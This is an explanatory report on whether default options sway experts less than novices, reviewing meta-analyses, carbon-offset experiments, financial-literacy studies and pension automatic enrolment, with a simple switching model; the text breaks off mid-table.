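# Do Defaults Influence Experts Less Than Novices? Evidence from Savers, Physicians and Software Developers

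## What is a default effect, and how could expertise change it?

A default is the option that takes effect when a person does nothing. An employer sets one when it enrols new staff in a pension plan unless they object, and a software company sets dozens when it ships a program with its settings already chosen. Many people leave defaults unchanged, so an option gains takers simply by being the default. The default effect is the share of people who end up with an option when it is the default minus the share who end up with it when it is not, measured in percentage points.

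Eric Johnson and Dan Goldstein published the standard example in 2003. They asked 161 people to imagine moving to a new US state and then to accept or change their default status as organ donors. Coglode's *We tend to accept the option pre-chosen for us* reports that 82% ended up as donors when donating was the default and 42% when it was not, a default effect of 40 percentage points.

Expertise could weaken or strengthen the default effect, depending on why people keep defaults. Someone who understands pension funds, or who has configured the same program many times, has less need for a ready-made answer. But that person may also be busier than a novice and have better reasons to trust whoever set the default, which would make them more likely to keep it.

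### Why people keep defaults

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) attributes default effects to ease, endorsement and endowment, following earlier work by Dinner and colleagues.

Ease is the simplest of these. Keeping a default requires nothing, while changing it takes time, effort and attention, which together make up the switching cost. This can be tiny or large. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement. Knowledge usually lowers the switching cost, since an expert knows where the setting is and what the alternatives mean. But an expert's time is often worth more, so losing the same ten minutes can matter more to the expert than to the novice.

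Endorsement means that people read the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted the designer. An expert already has opinions, so needs the advice less, and may be better at spotting a default that serves the seller. But an expert may also defer to a default because they know that a competent committee chose it after long debate. A novice who does not realise that anyone chose the setting cannot read it as advice.

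Endowment is the tendency to treat the default as something one already owns, so that moving away from it feels like a loss. Experience can weaken or strengthen this tendency. According to the coding guide that Jachimowicz and colleagues wrote for their raters, endowment may be stronger when people have little experience with the kind of choice in question. It may also be stronger when a default has been in place for a while and has become part of someone's life, as is often the case for longtime users of a program.

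Which cause matters most is unclear. Two trained raters scored how strongly each cause was probably at work in every study in the meta-analysis. Defaults that scored higher on endorsement or endowment had larger effects, by roughly 0.3 standard deviations per point on the rating scales, but the ease score made no difference. Jachimowicz and colleagues warn against reading much into the null result for ease, because the ratings were rough and researchers had seldom varied how hard the default was to change. Experiments in which people can leave the default by ticking one box are weak evidence about settings that lie four menus deep.

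### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 datasets where people made a yes-or-no choice, it raised uptake by an average of about 27 percentage points.

The results vary widely around that average. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were indistinguishable from zero, and two were significantly negative, meaning that fewer people took the option when it was the default. Sampling error could not explain 98% of the variation between studies. Defaults worked better in consumer choices and somewhat worse in environmental ones, but after Jachimowicz and colleagues accounted for nine study characteristics and the three causes, that share was still 92%. The nine characteristics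 did not include how much participants knew, so the meta-analysis does not show whether expertise matters, though expertise could explain some of the large remaining variation.

Researchers also dispute whether the published averages are believable. The dispute is about nudges in general, which change how a choice is presented without removing options or altering prices much. Defaults are one type of nudge. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, averaged 447 effects and got 0.43 standard deviations. They reported moderate publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish positive results and leave others unpublished. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, judged the bias severe. They reanalyzed the data with a set of statistical models that estimate what the missing studies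 would have shown, and the average fell to 0.04.

The average for "structure" nudges is more relevant here because that class includes defaults. It fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with an interval from zero to 0.43, and the data were inconclusive about whether there was an effect. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the average was 0.23 and the odds were about three to one in favour of an effect. They did not estimate the effect of defaults separately.

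Critics have disputed both numbers. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objected to averaging such different interventions, and Maier and colleagues agreed in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* that the differences between studies are an important issue. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a blog post without peer review, criticizes the correction models for assuming that true effects follow a symmetric bell curve. Because 91% of the published estimates are positive, a curve centred near zero forces the models to infer many unpublished negative results. The same data would arise if most nudges had small positive effects and a few had large ones. Using a method that drops the bell curve and looks only at positive results, the post estimates their average at 0.37, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60. This is a fair response to the claim that every positive finding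 is a fluke, but it cannot settle what nudges do on average, because an average of only positive results was bound to be above zero.

Newer syntheses tend to find small average effects that vary widely. Kaiser, Kloidt, Mata and Hertwig, whose abstract appears in RePEc's *New Economics Papers on Nudge and Boosting* (2025), pooled 838 effects from 269 meta-analyses of nudges, incentives and other attempts to change behaviour. The average effect was 0.17 before correction for publication bias and 0.06 after it, and the spread between effects was about twice the corrected average. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, put the corrected average for 144 estimates at zero. Nudges, with 11 estimates, were among the few interventions to keep some of their effect after correction, falling from 0.35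 to 0.17, though the interval reaches zero. Stehlík's *Signal vs. Noise* (2025) describes another synthesis, not named in the text, which covered 14 meta-analyses and found no feature of people or settings that reliably predicted where nudges work.

Defaults probably shift choices on average, but the 27-point estimate is probably somewhat high. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested their data for publication bias and found that, if anything, large effects were missing, but they acknowledge that such tests are unreliable when studies differ this much. The average matters less for comparing experts with novices, because the useful evidence comes from studies in which both groups faced the same default.

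### When the default gets expensive

Money is one source of the spread. Berger, Kilchenmann and colleagues (2022), in *Large but diminishing effects of climate action nudges under rising costs*, studied 11,159 customers of a large European airline group who paid to offset the emissions of their flights. Customers set a slider between immediate offsetting with sustainable aviation fuel and offsetting over twenty years by planting trees. The fuel cost far more than the trees, at €416.79 versus €12.82 for an economy seat from Zurich to Los Angeles. The slider moved once across its range and then stopped at one of six positions, which served as the default.

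About 43% of customers kept the default slider position and paid for it. When the default cost less than €50 more than the cheapest option, about half kept it. That share fell as the extra cost rose, and nobody kept the default when it cost about €800 more. Of those who moved the slider, 65% chose a cheaper offset.

The study has limits. Assignment was not fully random because the airline's platform used fixed quotas for the starting positions, and everyone in the data had already decided to pay for some offset. Customers facing a €700 default may also simply have lacked the money. Still, the sweep of the slider made it obvious that the position could change, so the differences are unlikely to come from customers failing to notice this. Customers seem to have weighed the cost of the default, and many still accepted it when the sum was small.

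### A model of switching

A simple model puts these pieces together. A person leaves a default only after noticing it, and then only if switching is worth the trouble:

share who leave = probability of noticing × probability that the gain from switching exceeds the switching cost

The second probability applies only to people who have noticed that they can switch. The two probabilities multiply, so a high value of one cannot make up for a low value of the other. If 90% of people would gain from switching but only 10% notice that they can, 9% leave the default.

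The default effect follows from the same ingredients. Take two options, A and B. Let *n* be the probability of noticing, *c* the switching cost, and *v* the amount by which a person values A over B, which is negative for someone who prefers B. When A is the default, the people who leave it are those who notice and prefer B by more than *c*, so the share with A is 1 − *n* × P(*v* < −*c*). When B is the default, the share with A is *n* × P(*v* > *c*). Subtracting the second share from the first gives

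default effect = 1 − *n* × P(|*v*| > *c*)

In words, the default effect is the share of people who would end up with whichever option was the default, either because they never noticed it or did not care enough to change it. Endorsement and endowment add a bonus *b* to the default option, so people act on a preference for another option only if it exceeds *c* + *b*. The formula assumes that *n*, *c* and *b* are the same whichever option is the default, which will often be untrue in real settings.

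Suppose that half of all novices notice a setting and that 40% of those care enough to change it if it is wrong for them. Their default effect is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 80 points. If 90% of experts notice the setting but care no more than novices do, their default effect is 64 points. If 80% of the experts who notice also care enough to change it, the effect falls to 28 points. Greater noticing alone therefore reduces the effect by only 16 points. This fits the review *Emotion Beyond Bias*, which reports that telling people about a nudge does not change how susceptible they are to it, but that whether they already wanted the option does matter. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, call for more varied research on disclosure, so that finding may not hold everywhere.

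Expertise can therefore shrink the default effect by raising *n*, lowering *c*, and firming up preferences so that more people have a *v* well away from zero. It can enlarge the effect through trust, which raises *b*, and through the higher value of an expert's time. If a novice needs 20 minutes to change a setting and values an hour at €30, switching costs €10. If an expert needs 5 minutes and values an hour at €120, switching also costs €10, so the expert's greater speed gives no advantage. In four experiments, White and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, found that short decision times increased the advantage of making the desired action the default, while with longer times that advantage was trivial or absent. A rushed expert may well be more likely to keep a default than a novice who has plenty of time.

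### Kinds of expertise, and kinds of default

Different kinds of expertise affect different parts of the model. Domain knowledge is understanding of the subject of the decision, such as finance or cryptography. It mostly affects preferences, because it lets a person see which option is better and by how much. Task experience is practice with the particular decision or tool, and it mostly affects noticing and the time a change takes. Technical sophistication is general skill with software and systems. It helps a person find and change a setting faster, but may not help them decide which value to choose.

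A person can have one kind of expertise without another. A cryptographer who opens an unfamiliar program has firm views on encryption but doesn't know that the program uses a weak cipher by default. A clerk who has used that program for ten years knows where the setting is but has no opinion about it. A programmer choosing a pension fund may find the online form easy but be as baffled as anyone else by the choice between funds. A study that recruits "experts" and finds a large default effect may only have recruited people with the wrong kind of expertise for the choice.

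The kind of default matters as much. A silent default doesn't interrupt users, so nothing reminds them it exists. An example is a program that sends usage data to its maker unless someone turns this off. An interrupting default causes a small inconvenience at each use. A coding agent, a program that writes and runs code on a user's behalf, has an interrupting default if it stops to ask for approval before each command.

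Whether people switch from a silent default depends mostly on whether they notice it, since someone who has never heard of the setting won't change it, however strong their preference. Everyone who uses the tool notices an interrupting default. Keeping it also takes time, which adds to the gain from switching. If a prompt takes five seconds and appears a hundred times a day, it takes more than eight minutes daily, so a five-minute change of setting saves more time than it takes before the first day is over. Frequent users then have a reason to switch even if they think the default is sound. Because experienced people often use the tool more, they can have a high rate of switching from an interrupting default without being any better at judging the risks.

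### How to test for a difference

To test whether defaults influence experts less than novices, a study needs four groups. It splits the experts at random between a version in which an option is the default and a version in which it is not, and does the same with the novices. The figures below are invented.

| Group | Take the option when it is the default | Take it when it is not | Default effect |
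|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Experts | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Experts who mostly favour the option | 80% | 75% | 5 points |

The default moves novices by 50 points and the experts in the second row by 15, so its effect is 35 points smaller among those experts. We use this difference between two differences to answer the question.

In the bottom row, the experts keep the default exactly as often as the novices do, but three quarters of these experts would have chosen that option without it. If the default never varied, an observer would see only the first column and wrongly conclude that the default influences both groups equally. An expert who keeps a default may agree with it, especially if another expert set it. An observer could also underestimate the effect of a default that most people reject. If 40% of a group keep a default and only 5% would otherwise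 have picked that option, the default has raised the share choosing it by 35 percentage points.

Varying the default is the only way to separate its influence from people's agreement with it. Jachimowicz and colleagues recommend adding an active choice, a design with no default in which people have to pick something to proceed, because it reveals what they prefer when nothing is pre-selected. If 55% of the novices in the table took the option under active choice, the two defaults would be shifting their choices by about the same amount in opposite directions.

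Large samples are hard to get because experts are scarce and expensive to recruit. With 100 people in each of the four groups, the 35-point difference between the novices and the experts in the second row would have a margin of error of about 18 points either way, and the study would usually miss a true difference of 10 points. With 50 experts in each version, their 15-point effect would have a margin of about 19 points and so would not be statistically significant, while the novices' effect easily would be. It is a common mistake to conclude from such a result that experts are immune. A researcher has to test the difference between the groups directly.

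Even a large study of this design can't fully isolate the effect of expertise, because nobody assigns expertise at random. Experts tend to be older and better paid than novices, and they often have more at stake in the decision. Any of these differences could change how they respond to a default. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing experts and novices with similar jobs and incomes, or by training a randomly chosen half of a group of novices and checking whether the default then influences them less. An afternoon of training can provide some domain knowledge, but not years of task experience.

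## Does knowing the subject weaken a default?

Löfgren, Martinsson and colleagues (2011), in *Are experienced people affected by a pre-set default option*, report an experiment on economists registering for a large environmental economics conference in Gothenburg in June 2008. Few people know more than environmental economists about carbon offsets, which are payments that aim to cancel out a person's own emissions by cutting emissions elsewhere. The researchers expected a weak default effect, partly because the economist John List had found that highly experienced consumers show almost no endowment effect.

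### Carbon offsets at an economics conference

The online registration form asked people whether they wanted to offset their flight, for €10 if they were coming from within Europe and €40 if from further away. A script randomly assigned each person a form with the offset already selected (opt-out), "I do not want to compensate" already selected (opt-in), or nothing selected (active choice).

Löfgren and colleagues analysed 240 people. They left out 136 who did not fly, 66 whose trips the organiser paid for, 41 who had already offset their trips and 93 whose browsers could not run the script.

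| Option already selected | People | Share who offset |
|---|---|---|
| No offset (opt-in) | 89 | 39.3% |
| Offset (opt-out) | 74 | 43.2% |
| Nothing (active choice) | 77 | 46.8% |

The default effect is 3.9 percentage points (43.2% minus 39.3%). A chi-square test on all three groups gave a p-value of 0.63, so chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 63% of the time. The paper doesn't report the group sizes, so we worked them out from its percentages and p-values.

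The price seems to have mattered much more than the default. Of those flying from within Europe, 53% offset their emissions, compared with 24% of those who faced the higher charge. Among the long-distance travellers, 14% offset when it was the default and 21% when it was not, but these groups had only 21 and 33 people, so this is weak evidence that the default discouraged offsetting.

A null result from 240 people does not rule out a fairly large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the 3.9-point difference runs from about −11 to +19 points. That excludes both the 40-point effect in the organ donation experiment and the 27-point average from the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues. A 15-point effect is still possible, and most companies and governments would value one that large from such a small change to a form. The experiment had a four-in-five chance of detecting a true effect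 of about 22 points, and less chance of detecting a smaller one. The paper reports margins of about 6 points around each percentage, which would be right if each group had 240 people. The groups were smaller, so the margins should be 10 or 11 points.

Still, the economists plainly noticed the question. About 39% of those who started at "no" switched to "yes", and 57% of those who started at "yes" switched to "no". In the switching model from the previous section, these rates are possible only if nearly everyone notices the default and cares enough to override it.

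### Were the economists different from other people?

Löfgren and colleagues concluded that default effects weaken with experience. But all their participants were experts, so the novices in this comparison come from other studies. The abstract of the working paper, *Does experience eliminate the effect of a default option?* (2009), suggests that so few people in earlier studies left the default because they were inexperienced or because switching was burdensome. Neither applied to the conference form, so either difference could explain its result. Löfgren and colleagues reply that the organ donation experiment found a large effect even though switching took one click. That is a reasonable answer, but those participants were making a hypothetical choice with no money at stake.

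In *Can Defaults Save the Climate?*, Araña and León (2013) also ran a field experiment on carbon offsets and found a significant default effect, with more people agreeing to pay under the opt-out. The contrast with the Gothenburg result is not evidence about expertise, because their abstract calls the participants only "subjects" and mentions no measure of what they knew. They also changed the wording of the request along with the default. The opt-in version asked people to pay for the programme, while the opt-out version asked whether they wanted to be excluded from paying.

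There is better evidence that ordinary travellers respond to offset defaults. *A Comparison of Tourists’ Valuation of Climate Change Policy* describes three experiments in which tourists were more likely to accept an offset charge when they had to opt out of it. *Air passenger willingness to pay for carbon offsets* (2025), a conference presentation, reports a significant default effect among people choosing between trips with real cash at stake. Berger and colleagues found that airline customers also often kept the default, at least when it was cheap. None of these studies included experts, and they differed in their prices and in how participants were asked.

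Even if the economists really were harder to influence, knowledge may not be the reason. Carattini and Tavoni (2016), in *How Green are Economists?*, examined who bought offsets at two conferences in environmental and ecological economics. People were more likely to buy if their institution was paying for the trip, and practical and ethical objections to offsets also played an important part. Many of these people had evidently made up their minds about offsets before they saw any form. Expertise can lead to a firm opinion, but a climate campaigner with no training in economics may hold an equally firm one. Löfgren and colleagues acknowledge that people who work on the environment may also care more about looking green, but they think this mattered little in their study because people registered in private.

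### The same default for people with different knowledge

*Do Nudges Reduce Disparities?* (Mrkva, Posner and colleagues, 2021) criticises the conference experiment for having no inexperienced group and no measure of experience. The paper's own studies compare participants with high and low knowledge.

In the first study, 825 American adults answered five questions about household finance, each with one answer that saved the most money. One question asked which of two equally large credit card debts to pay off first when one charged twice the interest of the other. For each question, the form randomly preselected the right answer, a wrong answer or no answer. Participants answered 78% of questions correctly when the right answer was preselected, 71% when nothing was, and 62% when a wrong answer was.

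Participants then took a multiple-choice test of financial literacy, on topics such as stocks and diversification, and an 11-question test of numeracy, on probabilities and percentages. Mrkva and colleagues measured socioeconomic status by averaging education, income and occupation. People who scored lower on any of the three measures were more influenced by the default.

The table gives the size of these differences in all four of the paper's experiments where people chose with and without a nudge. A good default multiplies the odds of a right answer by some factor. Each number in the table shows how many times as large that factor is when a person scores one standard deviation higher, so a number below 1 means the default influences higher scorers less.

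| Decisions | People | Financial literacy | Numeracy | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household finance | 825 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Finance, shopping and energy saving | 428 | 0.80 | 0.97* | 0.77 |
| Covid-19 precautions | 305 | 1.02* | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Finance and shopping, including MBA students | 287 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 1.01* |

*Not statistically significant. The second experiment mixed defaults with two other nudges, sorting the options and offering fewer of them.

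To see what 0.75 means, suppose two people would each get a question right half the time with no default. One is a standard deviation below average in financial literacy and the other is a standard deviation above. In the first study, each step from a bad default to none, and from none to a good one, multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.62 on average. For the less literate person, that factor is 1.62 / 0.75, or about 2.2, so the chance of a right answer rises from 32% with the bad default to 68% with the good one. For the more literate person, the factor is 1.62 × 0.75, or about 1.2, so the chance rises only from 45% to 55%.

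On real questions, people who know the right answer would mostly choose it anyway, so a good default has little room to help them. That alone could explain part of the difference in percentage points. Three questions in the first study help test this explanation because they had no right answer. They were about flight insurance, laptops and painkillers, and the form again preselected an option at random. People with lower financial literacy, numeracy or status were more likely to keep that option. Because the default was random, they can't have kept it more often simply because they already preferred it.

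The last experiment in the table included more knowledgeable people by adding 75 MBA students at an elite university to 212 people from an online panel. The students got 87% of the financial literacy questions right, compared with 64% for the panel. Defaults affected people with below-average financial literacy more than five times as much as those above average, and the difference remained after Mrkva and colleagues adjusted for which sample people came from. However, MBA students are well informed rather than expert. These studies show how defaults affect people across the ordinary range of knowledge, and applying the results to a professional with twenty years in the field requires some extrapolation.

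Mrkva and colleagues mention a conflicting 2002 study by Johnson, Bellman and Lohse, in which neither experience nor education changed the default effect. Mrkva and colleagues also found no link between numeracy and the default effect in their own second experiment, which they attribute partly to an unreliable three-question test. This explanation is plausible because longer tests gave the expected result in the other experiments, but they proposed it after seeing the data.

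### When the default is harmful

A harmful default tests expertise better than a helpful one because experts have a reason to resist it. In the first study by Mrkva and colleagues, one question described a person who always makes only the minimum payment on a credit card and should therefore choose the card with the lowest interest rate. When no card was preselected, 66% of participants chose that card, compared with 52% when a worse card was preselected.

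People with more knowledge did better than people with less, and the gap between them was widest when the default was bad and narrowest when it was good. Mrkva and colleagues describe this as bad nudges increasing disparities compared with good ones. This comparison makes the effect of bad nudges look larger than a comparison with no default would, because much of the gap was already there without one. The good default clearly helped less knowledgeable people catch up, but it is less clear how much the bad default widened the gap.

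Participants did not anticipate these effects. They put their chance of answering such a question correctly at 65% if the right answer was already selected and 64% if a wrong one was, but the true figures were 78% and 62%. Those with high financial literacy were less influenced than others but did not expect to be. Asking people whether defaults affect them is therefore a poor way to identify those who are unaffected.

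From 2000 to 2007, a fraudulent telemarketing firm called Suntasia persuaded people to reveal their bank account numbers, then charged them every month for practically worthless subscriptions. While the US Federal Trade Commission was suing the firm, the court had a letter sent to current subscribers. Those who had enrolled before 1 February 2007 would keep their subscription unless they phoned or posted a form, and those who had enrolled later would lose theirs unless they asked to keep it. Letzler, Sandler and colleagues (2017), in *Knowing when to Quit*, found that 99.8% left when cancellation was the default, 63.4 percentage points more than when people had to cancel for themselves.

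*Bad choice design can be particularly harmful for less educated individuals*, written by one of the researchers for LSE Business Review, reports that among people who received no letter, those in poorer and less educated neighbourhoods were 2.3 percentage points more likely to cancel than those in richer ones. Among people who received the letter saying that their subscription would continue, those in the richer neighbourhoods were 6.5 percentage points more likely to cancel.

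The letter gave everyone an explanation of the fraud and instructions for how to stop paying, but its five paragraphs were fairly complicated. Schooling probably helped people read it. That would also fit the earlier pattern, in which nobody had to read anything and a monthly charge may have been easier to notice when a bank balance was small.

The case is only indirect evidence about knowledge, because Letzler and colleagues had data on people's neighbourhoods, not on what each person understood. The court also split people by enrolment date rather than at random, and those who had enrolled earlier had already gone longer without cancelling. This could exaggerate the default's effect, but it could hardly explain most of the 63-point difference. Most people who had to act to escape the fraud didn't, and the gap between better-educated and less-educated neighbourhoods was only 6.5 points,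 about a tenth as large as the difference between defaults.

### Why less knowledgeable people keep defaults

Mrkva and colleagues expected people with weak number skills to feel more anxious and less certain about financial choices, and therefore to rely more on the default. In the experiment with the MBA students, they asked participants how they felt about the decisions. Less numerate people reported more anxiety, and more anxious people showed larger default effects. The estimated path from low status through low numeracy and anxiety to a larger default effect was small and only just statistically significant. Contrary to their prediction, uncertainty explained none of the difference. A third possible explanation, that people make up their preferences on the spot, mattered only when they tested it without the other two.

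This is weak evidence that anxiety is a cause, because participants weren't randomly assigned to be anxious, and people may be anxious because they sense that they are about to get the answer wrong. The null result also doesn't rule out uncertainty as a cause. Löfgren and colleagues describe a brain-imaging experiment by Fleming, Thomas and Dolan, who asked people to judge whether a tennis ball had landed in or out, with one answer set as the default. People kept the default more often when the call was harder. The same people made both the easy and hard calls, so differences in education or income can't explain this result.

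In *Incentives and Information as Driving Forces of Default Effects*, Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2015) study endorsement, in which people treat a default as advice, with or without any emotion. How much attention that advice deserves depends on what the recipient already knows and on whether whoever set the default wants what the recipient wants.

An experiment at the University of Bonn tested this with 288 participants, mostly undergraduates. In each of 50 rounds, a participant had to say whether a set of nine cards had more red or more black cards, and earned 50 points for a right answer. A coin flip decided whether they saw two of the cards or five. A second participant received a hint about the majority colour that was right 80% of the time, and then chose one colour as the default. The first participant could accept the default or opt out and choose for themselves.

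Suppose someone sees three black cards and two red ones. These favour a black majority by 11 to 5, a 69% chance. If the default is red and the person who set it is honest, the default favours red by 4 to 1. Taken together, the cards and the default make red about 65% likely, so the person should accept the default. Now suppose someone else sees four black cards and one red, which favour black by 15 to 1. Even with the same default, black is 79% likely, so this person should opt out. Two people can therefore reason perfectly well and respond differently to the same default.

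Participants behaved much like this. Altmann and colleagues paid some default setters for correct decisions and others for every decision of "red", correct or not. When everyone's interests were aligned, default setters passed on their hint 98% of the time and people accepted 90% of defaults. When default setters were paid for every red decision, they passed on their hint 56% of the time and people accepted 58% of defaults. When participants' cards gave them better information than the default setter had, they almost always rejected a default that contradicted those cards, whoever had set it. Those with weaker information rejected such defaults less often and paid attention to the default setter's motives.

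However, they did not pay enough attention. When the default setter had opposing interests, people with weaker information still accepted about 20% of the defaults that contradicted their cards, although in theory such defaults should carry no information. People who had seen two cards of the same colour, which gave them a 77% chance of being right, were hurt most. They knew almost as much as the default setter and would have earned more by ignoring defaults from setters who were, or might have been, working against them. People who had seen one card of each colour had nothing to lose by following the default, and people who had seen four or five matching cards mostly ignored it. So the people who know least are not always the ones a self-serving default harms most.

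### Separating knowledge from everything that comes with it

Mrkva and colleagues acknowledge that they did not manipulate financial literacy, numeracy or socioeconomic status, so they cannot say that any of these caused people to resist defaults. Researchers could get closer to an answer in several ways, which do not all rule out the same alternative explanations.

One way to isolate the effect of knowledge is to adjust statistically for people's other characteristics. In the first study by Mrkva and colleagues, financial literacy still mattered after they adjusted for numeracy and socioeconomic status, while status no longer mattered after they adjusted for the other two. In the second, financial literacy still mattered after they adjusted for general intelligence. This suggests that income and education matter mostly because they go along with knowledge and skill. But the adjustment depends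 on how well each characteristic is measured. The six-question intelligence test was an imperfect measure, and no test in these studies measured how strongly people cared about the answer.

Another test is whether knowledge helps only on its own subject. If financial literacy only reflects intelligence or a comfortable income, it should protect people from defaults in medicine as well as in banking. In April 2020, Mrkva and colleagues asked 305 people four questions about Covid-19 precautions, such as how to disinfect surfaces, with either the officially recommended answer or no answer preselected. Financial literacy made no detectable difference to the default effect. Skill with health numbers reduced it, but general numeracy did not do so significantly.

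Mrkva and colleagues take this as evidence that knowledge protects people mainly where it is relevant. The data offer some support for this, but less than the researchers suggest. The results for health numeracy (0.79) and general numeracy (0.81) are almost identical, yet only one was statistically significant. Health literacy, the most relevant kind of knowledge, also had a result of 0.79 but narrowly missed significance. Its confidence interval (0.60 to 1.02) overlaps with the one for financial literacy (0.83 to 1.40). Nearly everyone scored high on the health test, which left little variation to study. The design is good, so a larger experiment with harder questions would be worth running.

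The card experiment solves the problem more directly because how much each person knew in each round was random. The same student could be well informed in one round and nearly ignorant in the next, while their income, schooling and desire for points stayed the same. This is the best evidence that information by itself makes people less likely to follow a default that conflicts with it.

The experiment achieves this by leaving out most of what makes defaults powerful elsewhere. Nobody could overlook the default or put off the decision, and even accepting it required pressing a button. The result therefore concerns endorsement rather than ease or endowment. The published version, *Communicating through Defaults* (2025), adds an experiment in which people were more likely to follow a default than to accept equally informative advice. Some of a default's influence must then come from something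 other than the information it conveys, and knowing more may not reduce that part.

Firm preferences are the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because knowledge weakens defaults partly by giving people firm preferences. But people can also know what they want without being experts. Altmann and colleagues cite work by Bronchetti and others on low-income Americans filing their tax returns, in which a savings default had essentially no effect on people who already had strong plans to spend the money. A researcher could separate the effects of knowledge and preferences by asking people what they want and how much they care before they see any default, and then comparing experts with novices who care equally. None of the experiments on knowledge described here did this.

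Randomly assigning people to training would also help, but it is hard to teach them enough for a useful test. Mrkva and colleagues cite a review by Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer, who found that financial literacy lessons add little to what people know and that the gains soon fade. If an afternoon's course barely raises test scores and the people who took it still keep the default, that wouldn't show that knowledge fails to weaken defaults, because they learned so little.

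## Do financially literate people escape pension defaults?

A bad pension default can cost someone years of retirement income, far more than a bad default in an online experiment. Financially literate people have the knowledge to spot a bad default and a strong reason to change it. When researchers show people a form, the financially literate reject a default fund far more often than others do. But at work, where nobody makes people look at the form, general financial literacy is a surprisingly weak predictor of whether they keep the default.

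### Automatic enrolment and its three defaults

Many US employers offer a 401(k), a pension account that employees pay into from their salary, often with a matching payment from the employer. Under the older arrangement, employees had to fill in a form to join. Under automatic enrolment, the employer signs up new staff unless they opt out.

Automatic enrollment sets three defaults. The employee joins the plan, contributes a fixed share of salary, and has the money invested in a particular fund. People can keep some of these defaults and change others, for example by staying in the plan but doubling their contribution. The decisions require different amounts of knowledge. Most people can see that a matching payment from the employer is worth having, but choosing a fund well requires understanding fees and risk, so financial literacy should matter most for that decision.

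Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, compared people hired before and after a large US company introduced automatic enrolment. About 86% of those hired afterwards took part in the plan, compared with about 37% of earlier hires with a similar length of service, a default effect of roughly 49 points. The default was to contribute 3% of pay to a money market fund, a low-risk, low-growth investment. About three in five of the new participants kept both settings, a combination few earlier hires had chosen. Madrian and Shea attributed this to inertia and to employees taking the default as investment advice.

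Many people keep their pension defaults for years. *Asset Allocation and Information Overload* (Agnew and Szykman, 2004) cites research by James Choi and colleagues on plans with automatic enrolment. At first, 80% of participants accepted both the low default contribution and the cautious default fund. Three years later, over half of those people still had both.

The long-run effect on savings is much smaller than you would expect from these figures. In 2024 Choi, David Laibson and colleagues analysed nine 401(k) plans and estimated that automatic enrolment eventually raises saving by only about 0.6% of income. One reason is that employees often change jobs, and many take their money out when they do. The estimate is an average across employees, so we can't tell from it whether the effect fades faster among the financially literate. It could last longer for them if they know that the US taxes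 early withdrawals heavily and so leave the money alone.

### Choosing a fund on paper

Agnew and Szykman tested whether knowledge helps people reject a default fund. In the summer of 2003 they recruited about 400 people at a public university in the south-eastern United States. Most were university employees, from professors to maintenance staff, but some were local builders and tourists. Each person received $10 and a chance to win $500.

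Participants took a ten-question test on shares, bonds and funds. The average score was below half, and more than a third of participants got two or fewer questions right. Most (84%) knew that they could lose money in the stock market, but only 13% knew what a money market fund holds, and one in ten thought such funds were riskier than funds that buy shares.

Participants also divided an imaginary $1,000 of retirement savings between several funds, or put it all in the default, which was a money market fund. Agnew and Szykman split the participants into those who scored above average on the test and those who scored below. In the first experiment, 20% of the low scorers chose the default, compared with 2% of the high scorers. In the second, the figures were 25% and 4%.

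These gaps are large for such a modest difference in knowledge. The average score was so low that someone could get half the questions wrong and still count as a high scorer. But the default was always the money market fund, and less knowledgeable people may simply have wanted a safe fund.

Participants' choices among money market funds help separate the default's effect from a preference for safety. Some participants in the first experiment chose from sixty funds, including five money market funds with identical fees. The default was listed fourth among these five, and another had better past returns. Of the 43 people who split their money among several funds and included at least one money market fund, 20 included the default, twice as many as chose the money market fund with the best past returns.

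These people all wanted a money market fund, so the default label itself probably attracted some of them. Thirteen of the 20 were low scorers and seven were high scorers. Most of the other money market funds attracted equal numbers from both groups. Agnew and Szykman acknowledge that the numbers are too small for a statistical test.

The researchers attributed the default's appeal to information overload. Someone with more information than they can process looks for an easy option, such as the default. To test this, the researchers varied whether people saw six funds or sixty, and whether the details came in a single table or a booklet. Low scorers did report feeling more overwhelmed, but in the first experiment they chose the default less often with sixty funds than with six, the opposite of what overload should cause. Overload may still matter, but it does not explain the gap by itself.

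The experiments also cannot separate knowledge from income and education. After adjusting for other characteristics, people earning less than $20,000 scored 2.6 points lower on the ten-point test than those earning $60,000 or more. Some of the gap in choosing the default may therefore come from differences in income, education or other characteristics between, for example, professors and cleaners.

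### Choosing a plan before a deadline

New employees of public universities and colleges in Illinois have six months to choose one of three pension plans. They can never change their choice, and they do not pay into Social Security, the US state pension, through this job. The Traditional Plan pays an income for life, set by a formula. The Portable Plan is similar but is more generous to people who leave early. The Self-Managed Plan lets members invest their own accounts. Anyone who does not choose in time gets the Traditional Plan.

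Brown, Farrell and Weisbenner (2015), in *Decision-Making Approaches and the Propensity to Default*, surveyed 6,065 pension plan members and matched their answers to administrative records. Although 62% had a master's degree, a professional degree or a PhD, 27% had defaulted by letting the deadline pass. The true share was probably higher, because people who defaulted were less likely to have an email address on file, and so less likely to receive the survey.

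The test of financial literacy had two questions. One asked whether $200 earning 10% a year would grow to more than $240 in two years, and the other asked people to rate the riskiness of several investments. About 43% got both right. Brown and colleagues then estimated how strongly literacy and many other characteristics predicted defaulting, adjusting each for the others. We calculated the margins of error in the table from their standard errors.

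| Characteristic | Difference in chance of defaulting | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Answered both literacy questions correctly | 0.0 points | ±2.4 |
| Has a degree in finance or business | −2.0 points | ±3.3 |
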